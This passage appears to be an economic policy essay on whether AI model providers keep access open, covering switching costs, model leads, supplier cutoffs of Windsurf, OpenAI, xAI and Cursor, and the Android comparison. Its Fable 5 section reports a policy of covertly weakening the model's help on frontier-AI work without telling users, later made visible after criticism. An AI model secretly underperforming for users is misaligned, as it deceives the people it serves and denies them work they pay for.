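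Finally, outsiders should be able to check the reason. The government's letter of 12 June gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Some outside experts examined the research anyway and found the case for the order weak. Stamos said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for it. This evidence is limited because Moussouris was working at Anthropic's request and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. Even so, nobody has published evidence that Fable 5 posed a danger that other available models did not.

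The June order does little to support the comparison with Android, because the government closed access, Anthropic lost business, and the closure didn't result from a platform owner winning its market. The order also doesn't show that the danger justified the closure, and the system that followed is harder to check because its test and rules are secret. The new auditors could help if they examine how companies apply their limits, for example by checking whether a company's product teams were using a model while its customers waited.

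## The view that competition between AI providers keeps access open

An AI company that limits access to its best model risks losing customers to a company that doesn't. Some people therefore expect competition to keep access open even if every provider would prefer to close it. They argue that Google could tighten its terms because phone makers had nowhere else to go. Apple kept the iPhone's software for itself, and phones running a fork of Android came without the Play Store. A company that builds on an AI model can choose among several suppliers of similar quality, and sometimes it can switch by changing a few lines of code. In the break-even model, closure wouldn't pay because the provider would lose too much of its profit from access when customers left.

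Whether that is right depends mostly on how cheaply customers can move and how soon rivals match a new model.

### What a customer has to replace

A phone maker that left Google could not rewrite other companies' apps to work without Google Play Services, but most of what ties a customer to an AI model is work the customer did itself and can therefore change.

| Kind of tie | On Android | With an AI model |
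|---|---|---|
| Other companies' products | App catalogue | Agent tools, many of which work with several models |
| Code written for the platform | Other companies' calls to Play Services | The customer's own prompts and tests |
| What builds up through use | Users' habits | Stored conversations and project notes |
| Contracts | Distribution and revenue-share agreements | Data agreements and volume discounts |

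Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant that runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and wants to move it to Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November 2026. The company's engineers start with the agent tools, which are programs the model operates, such as one that runs a customer's tests. Each provider has its own format for describing tools to a model, so the engineers have to write an adapter.

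They then revise the prompts, the standing instructions that the product sends with each request. They might have had to do this even if they had stayed with the same supplier. Anthropic warned in its guidance for Fable 5, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that prompts written for earlier models were often too prescriptive for the new one.

Next, the engineers check that the product still works by running 500 old programming tasks three times each. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon's average cost as $6.86 per coding task, so the 1,500 runs cost about $10,000.

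Conversations already in progress add a smaller cost. A provider keeps a processed copy, or cache, of text its model has recently read, and charges much less to reuse it. A new provider has to read everything from the start. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charges by sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them in its cache and a Qwen model that did not. With 200,000 tokens of history, the Qwen model cost about 26 times as much. That was still 44% less than DeepSeek charged to read the same history without a cache, so the customer's only penalty for moving was the lost discount. At Neon's prices, reading 200,000 tokens costs 60 cents the first time and 3 cents from the cache. With 2,000 conversations in progress, the coding company would pay $1,200 once.

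If three engineers spend a month moving the company to another provider, at $15,000 each, the move costs about $56,000 in total. In the same Artificial Analysis comparison, Fable 5.2 costs $15.47 per coding task. If the company handles 20,000 such tasks a month, it saves $172,000 a month and recovers the cost of the move in ten days. The real saving would differ, because Artificial Analysis tested each model inside its maker's own coding tool.

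Contracts could delay the company's switch for longer. If it has promised to spend another $1 million with Anthropic this year in return for a volume discount, it owes that money even if it sends its requests elsewhere. Its customers may also have approved only Anthropic to process their source code, and each of them would have to approve Google too. The company can reduce these obstacles by signing up a second supplier before it needs one.

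### How often customers move

Developers who can easily change models do so often. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used data from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Many of these developers used several competing platforms at once, a practice called multi-homing. Older models lost ground because applications switched to other models, not because the applications lost users.

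OpenRouter attracts buyers who want the option to switch, and the sample leaves out large enterprises with negotiated contracts, which will probably switch more slowly, according to the paper. But coding agents and general-purpose agents are among OpenRouter's largest users, and their makers would lose the most if a provider kept its best model for its own applications. The sample is therefore more useful for judging this risk than for describing the whole market.

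Large companies seem much less likely to switch providers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* explains that companies add providers more often than they replace them. If a company that spends $1 million a year with OpenAI starts spending another $1 million with Anthropic, OpenAI's share of its AI budget halves, but OpenAI loses no income. A falling share is therefore weaker evidence that customers leave. But the company has now tested and approved a second model, so it could leave OpenAI quickly if it had a reason to. The 11% figure comes from a period when providers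 mostly sold their best public models to everyone, and more customers might leave a provider that stopped doing so.

Some customers have switched providers entirely. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

Other companies use a model router, software that sends each request to whichever model suits it, for example by trying a cheap model first and going to a stronger one only if the answer is poor. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* mentions one such system, FrugalGPT, that matched the best model's quality while cutting costs by up to 98%. A company with a router already has working connections to several providers, so it can switch models at little cost. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of AI suppliers that compete with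 their customers, concludes that a supplier gains less from squeezing those customers when switching costs are this low.

Falling prices support this view less than they seem to. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and that by early 2026 models at least as good cost $0.10, a 600-fold fall. Much of that fall came from better technology. Customers who want the best model have also saved far less, since GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, a 7.5-fold fall from GPT-3's price. Still, providers do cut prices even near the top of the market. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

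A low price also doesn't mean open access. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 at a 50% discount, but only for selected users.

### How long a lead lasts

The longer a company has the best model, the more it can gain by withholding it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and lists the models that set new records on it. From September 2024 to June 2026, a record lasted 53 days on average. OpenAI's o1 held the record for 104 days and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 16.

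OpenAI often broke its own records, though. By the release dates in Epoch's list, it held first place for 94% of that period, in three stretches of about six to seven months each. A company can therefore stay ahead for a while even though each of its models is soon out of date. But OpenAI's lead was narrow just before Anthropic took the record with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best model scored 161.7 and Anthropic's 157.7. The record had been rising by 14 points a year, so Anthropic was about three and a half months behind.

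The lead changed hands faster in the autumn. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 was first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 58 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google's new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, overtook it with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon came third the next day with 61. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also held the top two places on Epoch's index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

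Overall rankings hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. A company might therefore have a longer lead in one field than the general indexes suggest.

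At least in coding, no company had such a lead in November. Artificial Analysis scored Neon at 59 as a coding agent and Fable 5.2 at 58, and Neon cost less than half as much per task. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.2 from other coding products, their makers could have switched to Neon.

The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in July that the leading companies had been overtaking one another every month or two, and that none had a sustainable lead or a clear way to get one. Products don't stay unique for long either. OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT Work at the time, which did much the same as Anthropic's CoWork. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans also contrasted OpenAI with Google in the 2000s, which already had something that worked very well and that nobody else could do. Google had its search business to build on when it set terms for phone makers.

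### The money from selling access

Short leads also give a company less time to earn back the cost of a model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that AI companies earn their best margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. Ball was objecting to government delays, but a company that withholds its own model also loses those months of higher margins.

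Suppose a company can make $1 billion of profit a month by selling access to a new model, until rivals match it after four months. Selling access from the start earns $4 billion. If the company keeps the model to itself for the first two months, it earns only $2 billion from access, so its own products must make an extra $2 billion in those two months to make up the difference.

Ball also pointed out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. Nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public gave them another reason to protect their API income, since investors would examine their accounts.

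In July 2026, Sam Altman gave a different reason for rejecting hoarding, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing" in an interview quoted by Big Technology. But his statement doesn't bind OpenAI, so the company's need for revenue is a better reason to expect it to keep selling access.

Providers' need for API revenue may shrink. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported in July that Anthropic had earned most of its money from API access a year earlier but now had a strong mix of API sales and its own products. A company that depends less on API sales loses less when API customers leave.

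### Lock-in through tools and context

The main reply to the competition view is that customers can find it hard to leave a provider even when models are interchangeable. An AI agent works better when it has a project's history, permission to use the company's systems and a record of earlier mistakes. If one provider stores all of this, a customer who switches to a competitor could lose months of accumulated context.

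OpenAI added a feature of this kind to its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-6 Astra. During a long job, Codex can now keep notes, such as why an attempted repair failed, and the model can search earlier messages and test results. A provider can create lock-in this way without intending to, because the feature also makes the product more useful. The degree of lock-in depends on whether customers can take the notes with them. The test with DeepSeek and Qwen showed that another model can read a long history cheaply, but the customer must have a copy to send.

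*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of exporting stored memory and document databases can rise even while token prices fall. The technology publisher O'Reilly says that each new frontier model has more of its behaviour built into its weights, where customers can't see or edit it. This may make switching easier because customers have fewer instructions to rewrite, but their products will also depend more on behaviour particular to one model.

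Shared standards limit this kind of lock-in. Anthropic created the best-known one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which defines a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. Connecting five applications to the same twenty tools would otherwise take a hundred separate connectors, but with MCP each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of twenty-five. If the coding company's tools support MCP, it can keep its connections to them when it changes models.

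MCP is also controlled differently from Google Play Services. Google kept the power to decide which phones could use its interfaces, while Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. O'Reilly considers this at least a partial guarantee of independence.

But MCP doesn't cover everything that ties a customer to a provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that sign-in, the choice of model and the user interface still partly depend on the provider, and that a company can use an open standard to strengthen its own position. A provider could support MCP fully and put its most useful new functions outside it, much as Google kept publishing AOSP while it moved functions into Play Services. Customers are safest if they keep their own copies of prompts, notes and test results. O'Reilly quotes the developer Addy Osmani, who sees colleagues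 constantly rewriting the software around their models, which suggests that many of them still control that software.

### When every provider tightens

Competition helps customers only if at least one good provider stays open. In late June 2026, government intervention kept both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from the public. Developers could still use older models and open-weight models, but switching between the two leading American companies would not have given them access to either company's newest model.

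Providers can also adopt the same limits without an order or an agreement. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both ban customers from using their models' output to develop competing models, so a customer who leaves Anthropic over this ban faces it again at OpenAI. *The Inference Bottleneck* doesn't settle how far this could go, because it models a single supplier and leaves coordinated limits among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to later research.

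Joint limits on access should be hard to maintain, because a company that abandons them can usually win customers from the others. But it needs enough computing power to serve those customers. When Google had too little computing power to fill Meta's order, it would have had little to offer another customer of that size who wanted to leave Anthropic or OpenAI.

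## Do AI companies cut off customers who compete with them?

A provider can leave its model open to most customers and limit only those that compete with it. A coding tool that runs on Claude, for example, competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. If companies close a platform once they have won, Anthropic is likely to restrict the tool's access as soon as its makers can't easily leave. If companies close access to prevent misuse and copying, Anthropic is likely to limit the tool only when its makers might do something risky, such as train a model on Claude's answers. If competition keeps access open, any limit is unlikely to last long, because the tool's makers can switch to another model.

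The list below covers the main public disputes since June 2025. In the one with Figma and Canva, neither company is known to have lost access.

| Date | Supplier / customer | Notice | Stated reason | Commercial interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic / Windsurf | Under a week | Reported sale to OpenAI, scarce computing power | Keep Claude out of a rival's coding tool | Access back for paid users in July |
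| August 2025 | Anthropic / OpenAI | None reported | Breach of terms | Avoid helping a rival's next model | Exception for benchmarks and safety tests |
| January 2026 | Anthropic / xAI | None reported | Ban on competing use | Avoid helping a rival's coding models | xAI's staff lost Claude |
| January to May 2026 | Anthropic / subscribers using outside coding tools | None in January | Faults it couldn't diagnose, then capacity | Steer users to Claude Code or the API | Use allowed again under a separate credit |
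| February 2026 | Google / subscribers using OpenClaw | None | Not reported | Limit heavy use at a flat price | Accounts restricted |
| June 2026 | Anthropic / developers of frontier models | None to the user | Faster AI development without safeguards | Keep Fable 5's help for its own research | Hidden limit became visible |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic / Figma and Canva | Weeks, but not of the full product | Not reported | Sell its own design tool | Figma left the partnership |
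| August 2026 | OpenAI / Cursor | 76 days | Distrust of SpaceX | Strengthen its own coding agent | New models withheld at once |

### Customers that belong to a rival

Windsurf makes a coding tool that offers Claude alongside other models. In early June 2025, shortly after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy the company for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity it sold to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and was willing to keep paying, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other hosting companies, but not enough, so it removed the models from its free plan and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Users could still use Claude in Windsurf by opening an account with Anthropic and paying it directly.

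Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners, and Kaplan thought it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf when the shortage meant some customer had to get less.

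Later events support that reading. OpenAI's deal fell through, Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and Cognition, another maker of coding software, took over the rest of the company. On 16 July, Windsurf's paid users got the newer Claude Sonnet 4 as part of their plans. Anthropic was adding computing power that summer, which may have helped it restore access. But Windsurf still competed with Claude Code when it regained access, so Anthropic probably objected mainly to OpenAI rather than to a competing coding tool.

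On 1 August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and harmful requests, according to a Wired report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had also used Claude Code before GPT-5's release, in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test one another's models, and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic in return.

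Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that this exception covered OpenAI, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic hadn't made that clear. The exception matters because the two companies disagreed mainly about what OpenAI was doing. Measuring a competitor's model differs from copying it, but a developer can also use the results to see where its own model needs work. Only the two companies have the records that would show how OpenAI used Claude.

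In January 2026, engineers at Elon Musk's AI company xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, their coding tool. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a memo from xAI co-founder Tony Wu, who told staff that Cursor had called this a new Anthropic policy for "all its major competitors". Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor's other users.

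One of those competitors, SpaceX, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August, having already absorbed xAI. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath, in testimony about distillation, that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

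OpenAI's contract let it cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but refused to supply any new models during the notice period, including Astra, its next one. For a coding tool, this may matter more than the date access ends, because its users want the newest models.

Musk's admission makes copying a credible reason for the withdrawal. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex. The withdrawal also protects only partly against copying, because developers can keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own keys, and the models' answers will still appear in software that SpaceX owns. However, OpenAI has a direct contract with each of those developers.

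Anthropic could have made the same argument. In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had jointly released a model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor offered on every plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Instead, within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor (State of AI, 2026, *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk*).

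OpenAI had much less to lose than Anthropic by leaving Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, while State of AI describes Claude as the most heavily used family of models there. If Cursor spent $1 billion a year on outside models, in proportion to traffic, and Claude handled half of that traffic, leaving would cost OpenAI $50 million a year in sales and Anthropic $500 million. Anthropic had also been buying computing power from SpaceX since May, and SpaceX could have ended that arrangement if Anthropic left. Anthropic gave no reason for staying, so outsiders can't tell whether the sales or the computing power mattered more.

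### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms ban customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. State of AI describes this as broader than the equivalent terms at OpenAI and Google, which restrict the training of competing models.

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that runs on Claude and also wants a model of its own. A ban on using Claude's answers to train competing models would still let the company sell the assistant and train its model on code that its customers had agreed to share. Anthropic's wider wording could also prohibit the assistant itself, because it competes with Claude Code.

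In practice, Anthropic sells to many such companies. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025), Kaplan said in June 2025 that "we're not trying to compete with our customers" and expected to work with Cursor for a long time, even though Cursor was already building its own models. But a supplier that rarely enforces a broad ban can choose whom to enforce it against. Anthropic can tolerate a coding tool for years and still have grounds to cut it off when a rival buys it.

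These terms resemble Google's anti-fragmentation agreements. Both restrict products that could replace the supplier's own, and a company that breaches them can lose access for all its products. But Anthropic's terms are narrower, because they cover only what a customer does with Claude, whereas Google's agreements covered every Android phone a maker sold. A Claude customer can also sell a product that runs on Gemini, or train a model without using Claude, and keep its account.

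A Claude customer can therefore prepare an alternative before it leaves, which Google's agreements prevented. Preparing one is easier for a company that builds applications than for one that trains frontier models. AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies, so a model developer that can't use the best coding model on its own training software works more slowly than a competitor that can.

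The notice a customer gets also depends on its contract. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days because that was the maximum in their agreement, while Windsurf had less than a week. A coding tool that supports many models today may lose the right to all of them by next year. Companies that buy these tools never see the contracts with the tool's suppliers, so State of AI advises them to ask whether those suppliers can cancel after a takeover.

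### Subscriptions in outside coding tools

Anthropic also sells Claude through flat monthly subscriptions, which are much cheaper for heavy users than the API. Outside coding tools such as OpenCode let people get this lower price by logging in with their subscriptions, and the tools identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said that such tools caused faults the company could not properly diagnose, and that users then blamed Claude. An automatic filter also banned some subscribers by mistake, and Anthropic reversed those bans.

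In early April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, a tool that runs AI agents around the clock. This time the reason was capacity. Cherny said that Anthropic was giving priority to "our customers using our products and API", as quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). People could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid for the amount they used.

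Cost is a convincing reason to limit heavy use. One programmer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200. An agent that works all night can use far more tokens than a person typing requests.

However, the programmer was describing Anthropic's own tool. If a subscriber can get $1,000 worth of Claude for $200 in Claude Code, a competitor that buys the same amount through the API must charge five times as much to cover its costs. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The gap is smaller for the average subscriber, who doesn't use the full allowance, and Claude Code limits how fast people can use theirs. But a cap on tokens would have controlled Anthropic's costs whichever tool the subscriber used, so the need to save computing power is a better explanation for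 the limit than for Claude Code's exemption.

Google seems to have had a similar problem. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a post on a personal blog, reports that on 12–14 February 2026, subscribers to Google's most expensive Gemini plan lost access without warning after using it through OpenClaw. If the post is right, two competing companies with different products reacted to the same tool in the same way within two months, which makes cost a more likely explanation.

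OpenAI instead collaborated with OpenCode on a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, released within days of Anthropic's January block, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026). In March, Hugging Face invited people who had lost access to switch to open-weight models in *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026).

In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, but only with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that some angry users said they were switching to Codex, and that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it. Axios expects every provider to abandon unlimited use eventually, because they all face the same costs. OpenAI may therefore stay generous only while it has spare computing power and wants to win Anthropic's customers.

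### Fable 5 and AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made the model give paying customers weaker help with building frontier models. It disclosed this limit in a passage of the model's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips or the software that trains a model on thousands of chips at once.

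Fable 5 users would get no notice when this happened. The original passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), lists three methods Anthropic could use: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

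Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company is uncertain how severe this risk is. It adds that the terms of service already forbid building competing models with Claude, and that an automatic limit also stops people who would ignore the terms.

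Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, so the frontier would keep advancing while Anthropic's advantage grew.

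Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, accepted Fable 5's limits on hacking and biological weapons but not this one. His former team had published the design that all leading language models now use, and Anthropic had benefited from it like everyone else. He compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding people to use its search engine for research on search engines. He warned that such sudden changes make developers doubt whether they can rely on any single provider.

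The comparison with Microsoft works well for a company that only wants help with its training software. It works less well for distillation, because a model's answers can help train a competing model, while nobody can reproduce a word processor by typing documents in it. But Anthropic had a separate safeguard against distillation, and the disputed limit also covered engineering help that didn't involve copying anything from Claude.

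Anthropic kept the limit but stopped hiding it. It apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Under the new policy, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests in Anthropic's apps, and the user sees a notice. The API refuses them and returns a reason. Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

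Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but defended the limit. On this view, a company may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models even if its motives are partly competitive. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's right to choose what it sells, but making it means accepting that safety may not be the only motive.

A limit based purely on risk would make exceptions for competitors whose safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic's classifiers detect the subject of a request, so they treat careful and careless competitors alike. One heading in the system card calls them "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic also exempts itself, which is fair only if its own AI research is safer than everyone else's. Its competitors have no reason to accept that, and outsiders can't easily check it. The limit is narrow, though, and a company that builds ordinary applications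 on Fable 5 should rarely notice it.

### When the supplier enters its customers' markets

A supplier can also hurt a customer by selling a similar product, even without restricting the customer's access. Several weeks before launching its own design tool, Claude Design, Anthropic asked the design-software companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners. Just before the launch, it added so many features that the tool competed directly with theirs, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Figma withdrew from the partnership, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

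Field's complaint gives only Figma's side, and it is about Anthropic's honesty, not access to Claude. Partners who help prepare a launch may reveal their plans or delay their own products. If Anthropic had told Figma from the start what Claude Design would do, Figma could have decided whether to help a competitor.

App developers on Android have faced the same risk. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen Wen and Feng Zhu, 2019) compared apps in markets that Google threatened to enter with apps in markets it didn't, before and after the threat. Developers responded by updating the threatened apps less and charging more for them. They stayed on Android but moved their work to new apps and to existing ones that Google wasn't threatening.

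Users of the threatened apps therefore paid more for products that improved more slowly, even before Google had taken any customers. But some of the work that developers dropped may have been wasteful, since many of those apps already offered similar features. The study measured how developers reacted to competition from Google on a platform that stayed open to them, so it can't show what would have happened if Google had also cut them off.

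Companies that build on AI models may react similarly. A design company that expects Anthropic to copy its simplest features has a reason to spend less on them and more on things Anthropic is unlikely to build, such as tools for a particular industry. Some companies, such as Cursor and Harvey, have gone further and begun to replace their suppliers by training their own models.

AI companies have a financial incentive to keep supplying competitors. Anthropic, for example, gets paid every time someone uses a Claude-based feature in Canva. Google lacked this incentive with most free apps.

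The supplier can still give its own products an advantage. Long reports that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to weaken their models for their own applications as they do for customers. If a safety filter interrupts a competitor's product but not the supplier's, the competitor's product will seem less reliable even though both use the same model.

### Which explanation fits which case

The four customers that lost direct access all either developed frontier models or had ties to a company that did. OpenAI and xAI were developers themselves, SpaceX had bought Cursor, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. In the public cases, companies that competed only through their applications kept their access. Windsurf is the most informative example because it competed with Claude Code throughout but lost access only while OpenAI was expected to buy it.

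This pattern fits the concern about copying better than it fits the Android comparison, since a frontier developer can distil a competitor's model, as xAI did with OpenAI's. But a company might also just not want to help its strongest rivals. Either motive would lead it to cut off the same customers, so we can't tell which motive it had from whom it cuts off.

The timing also doesn't fit the pattern of a company closing its platform after winning the market. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, Anthropic was generally considered the leader in coding models, but competing companies' best models were close in quality. OpenAI left Cursor when OpenAI's models had only a small share of Cursor's traffic. In the earlier break-even model, a supplier with few sales to lose can afford to withdraw even if it has no market power.

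The limits on outside coding tools are more like what Google did. Anthropic made its own tool the cheapest way to use its model, much as Google gave the best terms to phone makers that favoured its search engine. But Anthropic partly reversed the policy within months, while OpenAI was openly trying to win over the affected users. Competition was probably one reason, but the new credit also solved Anthropic's cost problem, and Anthropic didn't say which mattered more.

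Competition has helped developers of frontier models less. Anthropic stopped hiding its limit on using Fable 5 for frontier model development, but it kept the limit. Bans on training competing models have also survived every dispute, and OpenAI notes that even xAI's terms resemble its own.

Anthropic features in most of these cases, so they may reflect one company more than the industry. Axios suggests it features so often because it was the favourite of programmers who use agents heavily and was struggling to find enough computing power for them. The record also leaves out anything suppliers and customers settled privately. A customer that gets a new model a month late, or a smaller discount than its competitors, may say nothing in public because it still needs the supplier.

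How OpenAI treats other coding tools would help show why it left Cursor. If independent tools that compete with Codex keep getting OpenAI's newest models on the same day as Codex, distrust of SpaceX is the better explanation. If they start getting those models later, OpenAI is probably protecting Codex. Anthropic faces a similar test with Cursor, which is training its own model on SpaceX's computers. As that model improves, Cursor will compete more with Claude and need it less, so Anthropic would lose less revenue by cutting Cursor off.

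## Can freely downloadable models keep access open?

A coding company that loses access to Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model and run it for as long as it likes, because nobody can revoke its copy. If such models are good and cheap enough, closing a platform will mostly drive customers to them, so a provider may decide that closing isn't worthwhile.

Android's code gave phone makers a similar alternative. Anyone could copy it from 2008, yet Google still set the terms for most phone makers. Open-weight models will restrain AI companies more than Android's open-source code restrained Google only if they have what the copies of Android lacked.

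### What the copies of Android lacked

Amazon and Huawei made the most serious attempts to sell Android devices without Google. Amazon's fork, Fire OS, launched in 2011 on the Kindle Fire, a $199 tablet that people bought mainly to read books and watch films. Amazon already sold both, so its customers hardly missed Google. Fire OS later did well on Amazon's TV sticks for the same reason.

Phones were harder because people expect a phone to run the apps their friends use and their banks offer. When Amazon launched the Fire Phone in July 2014, its store had about 240,000 apps, while Google's had more than a million. The phone had no Google Maps or YouTube app, and developers whose apps relied on Google Play Services had to rewrite parts of them. Amazon took a $170 million charge that autumn, mostly for unsold phones, and gave up on the phone in 2015. Missing apps were only part of the problem,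 because Amazon had also priced the phone like an iPhone and sold it through only one American carrier.

Huawei's experience is better evidence. In May 2019, the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, which stopped Google from supplying its apps and Play Services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use AOSP, and in September it launched the Mate 30 without Google's apps or Play Services. This made almost no difference to customers in China, where phones already came without the Play Store, but customers elsewhere lost the store and many of the apps they used every day. By the second quarter of 2020, Huawei's sales had grown in China and fallen sharply abroad, and China accounted for more than two-thirds of the phones it sold.

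Huawei had the same code in both markets, so the code can't explain the difference. Patriotic buying in China may explain some of it, and the pandemic makes the 2020 figures harder to interpret. Later figures are less useful because from September 2020 US rules also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, which hurt it in China too.

Huawei built its own app store and a replacement for Play Services. These supplied the missing functions, but Huawei still had to persuade thousands of foreign developers to support them.

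### What an open-weight model lacks

An open-weight model needs much less from its maker. Its weights contain what it learned in training, so it can write code or summarise a contract on a computer with no connection to the maker. It also doesn't have to pass the maker's tests before other software will work with it. Many agent tools already work with several models, as the earlier discussion of switching costs showed.

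Outsiders can supply the rest quickly, as they did for Meta's most recent large release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered the model over an API on the day its weights came out, 15 October. Several free programs could already run it. Developers can train it further on their own data with free tools, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

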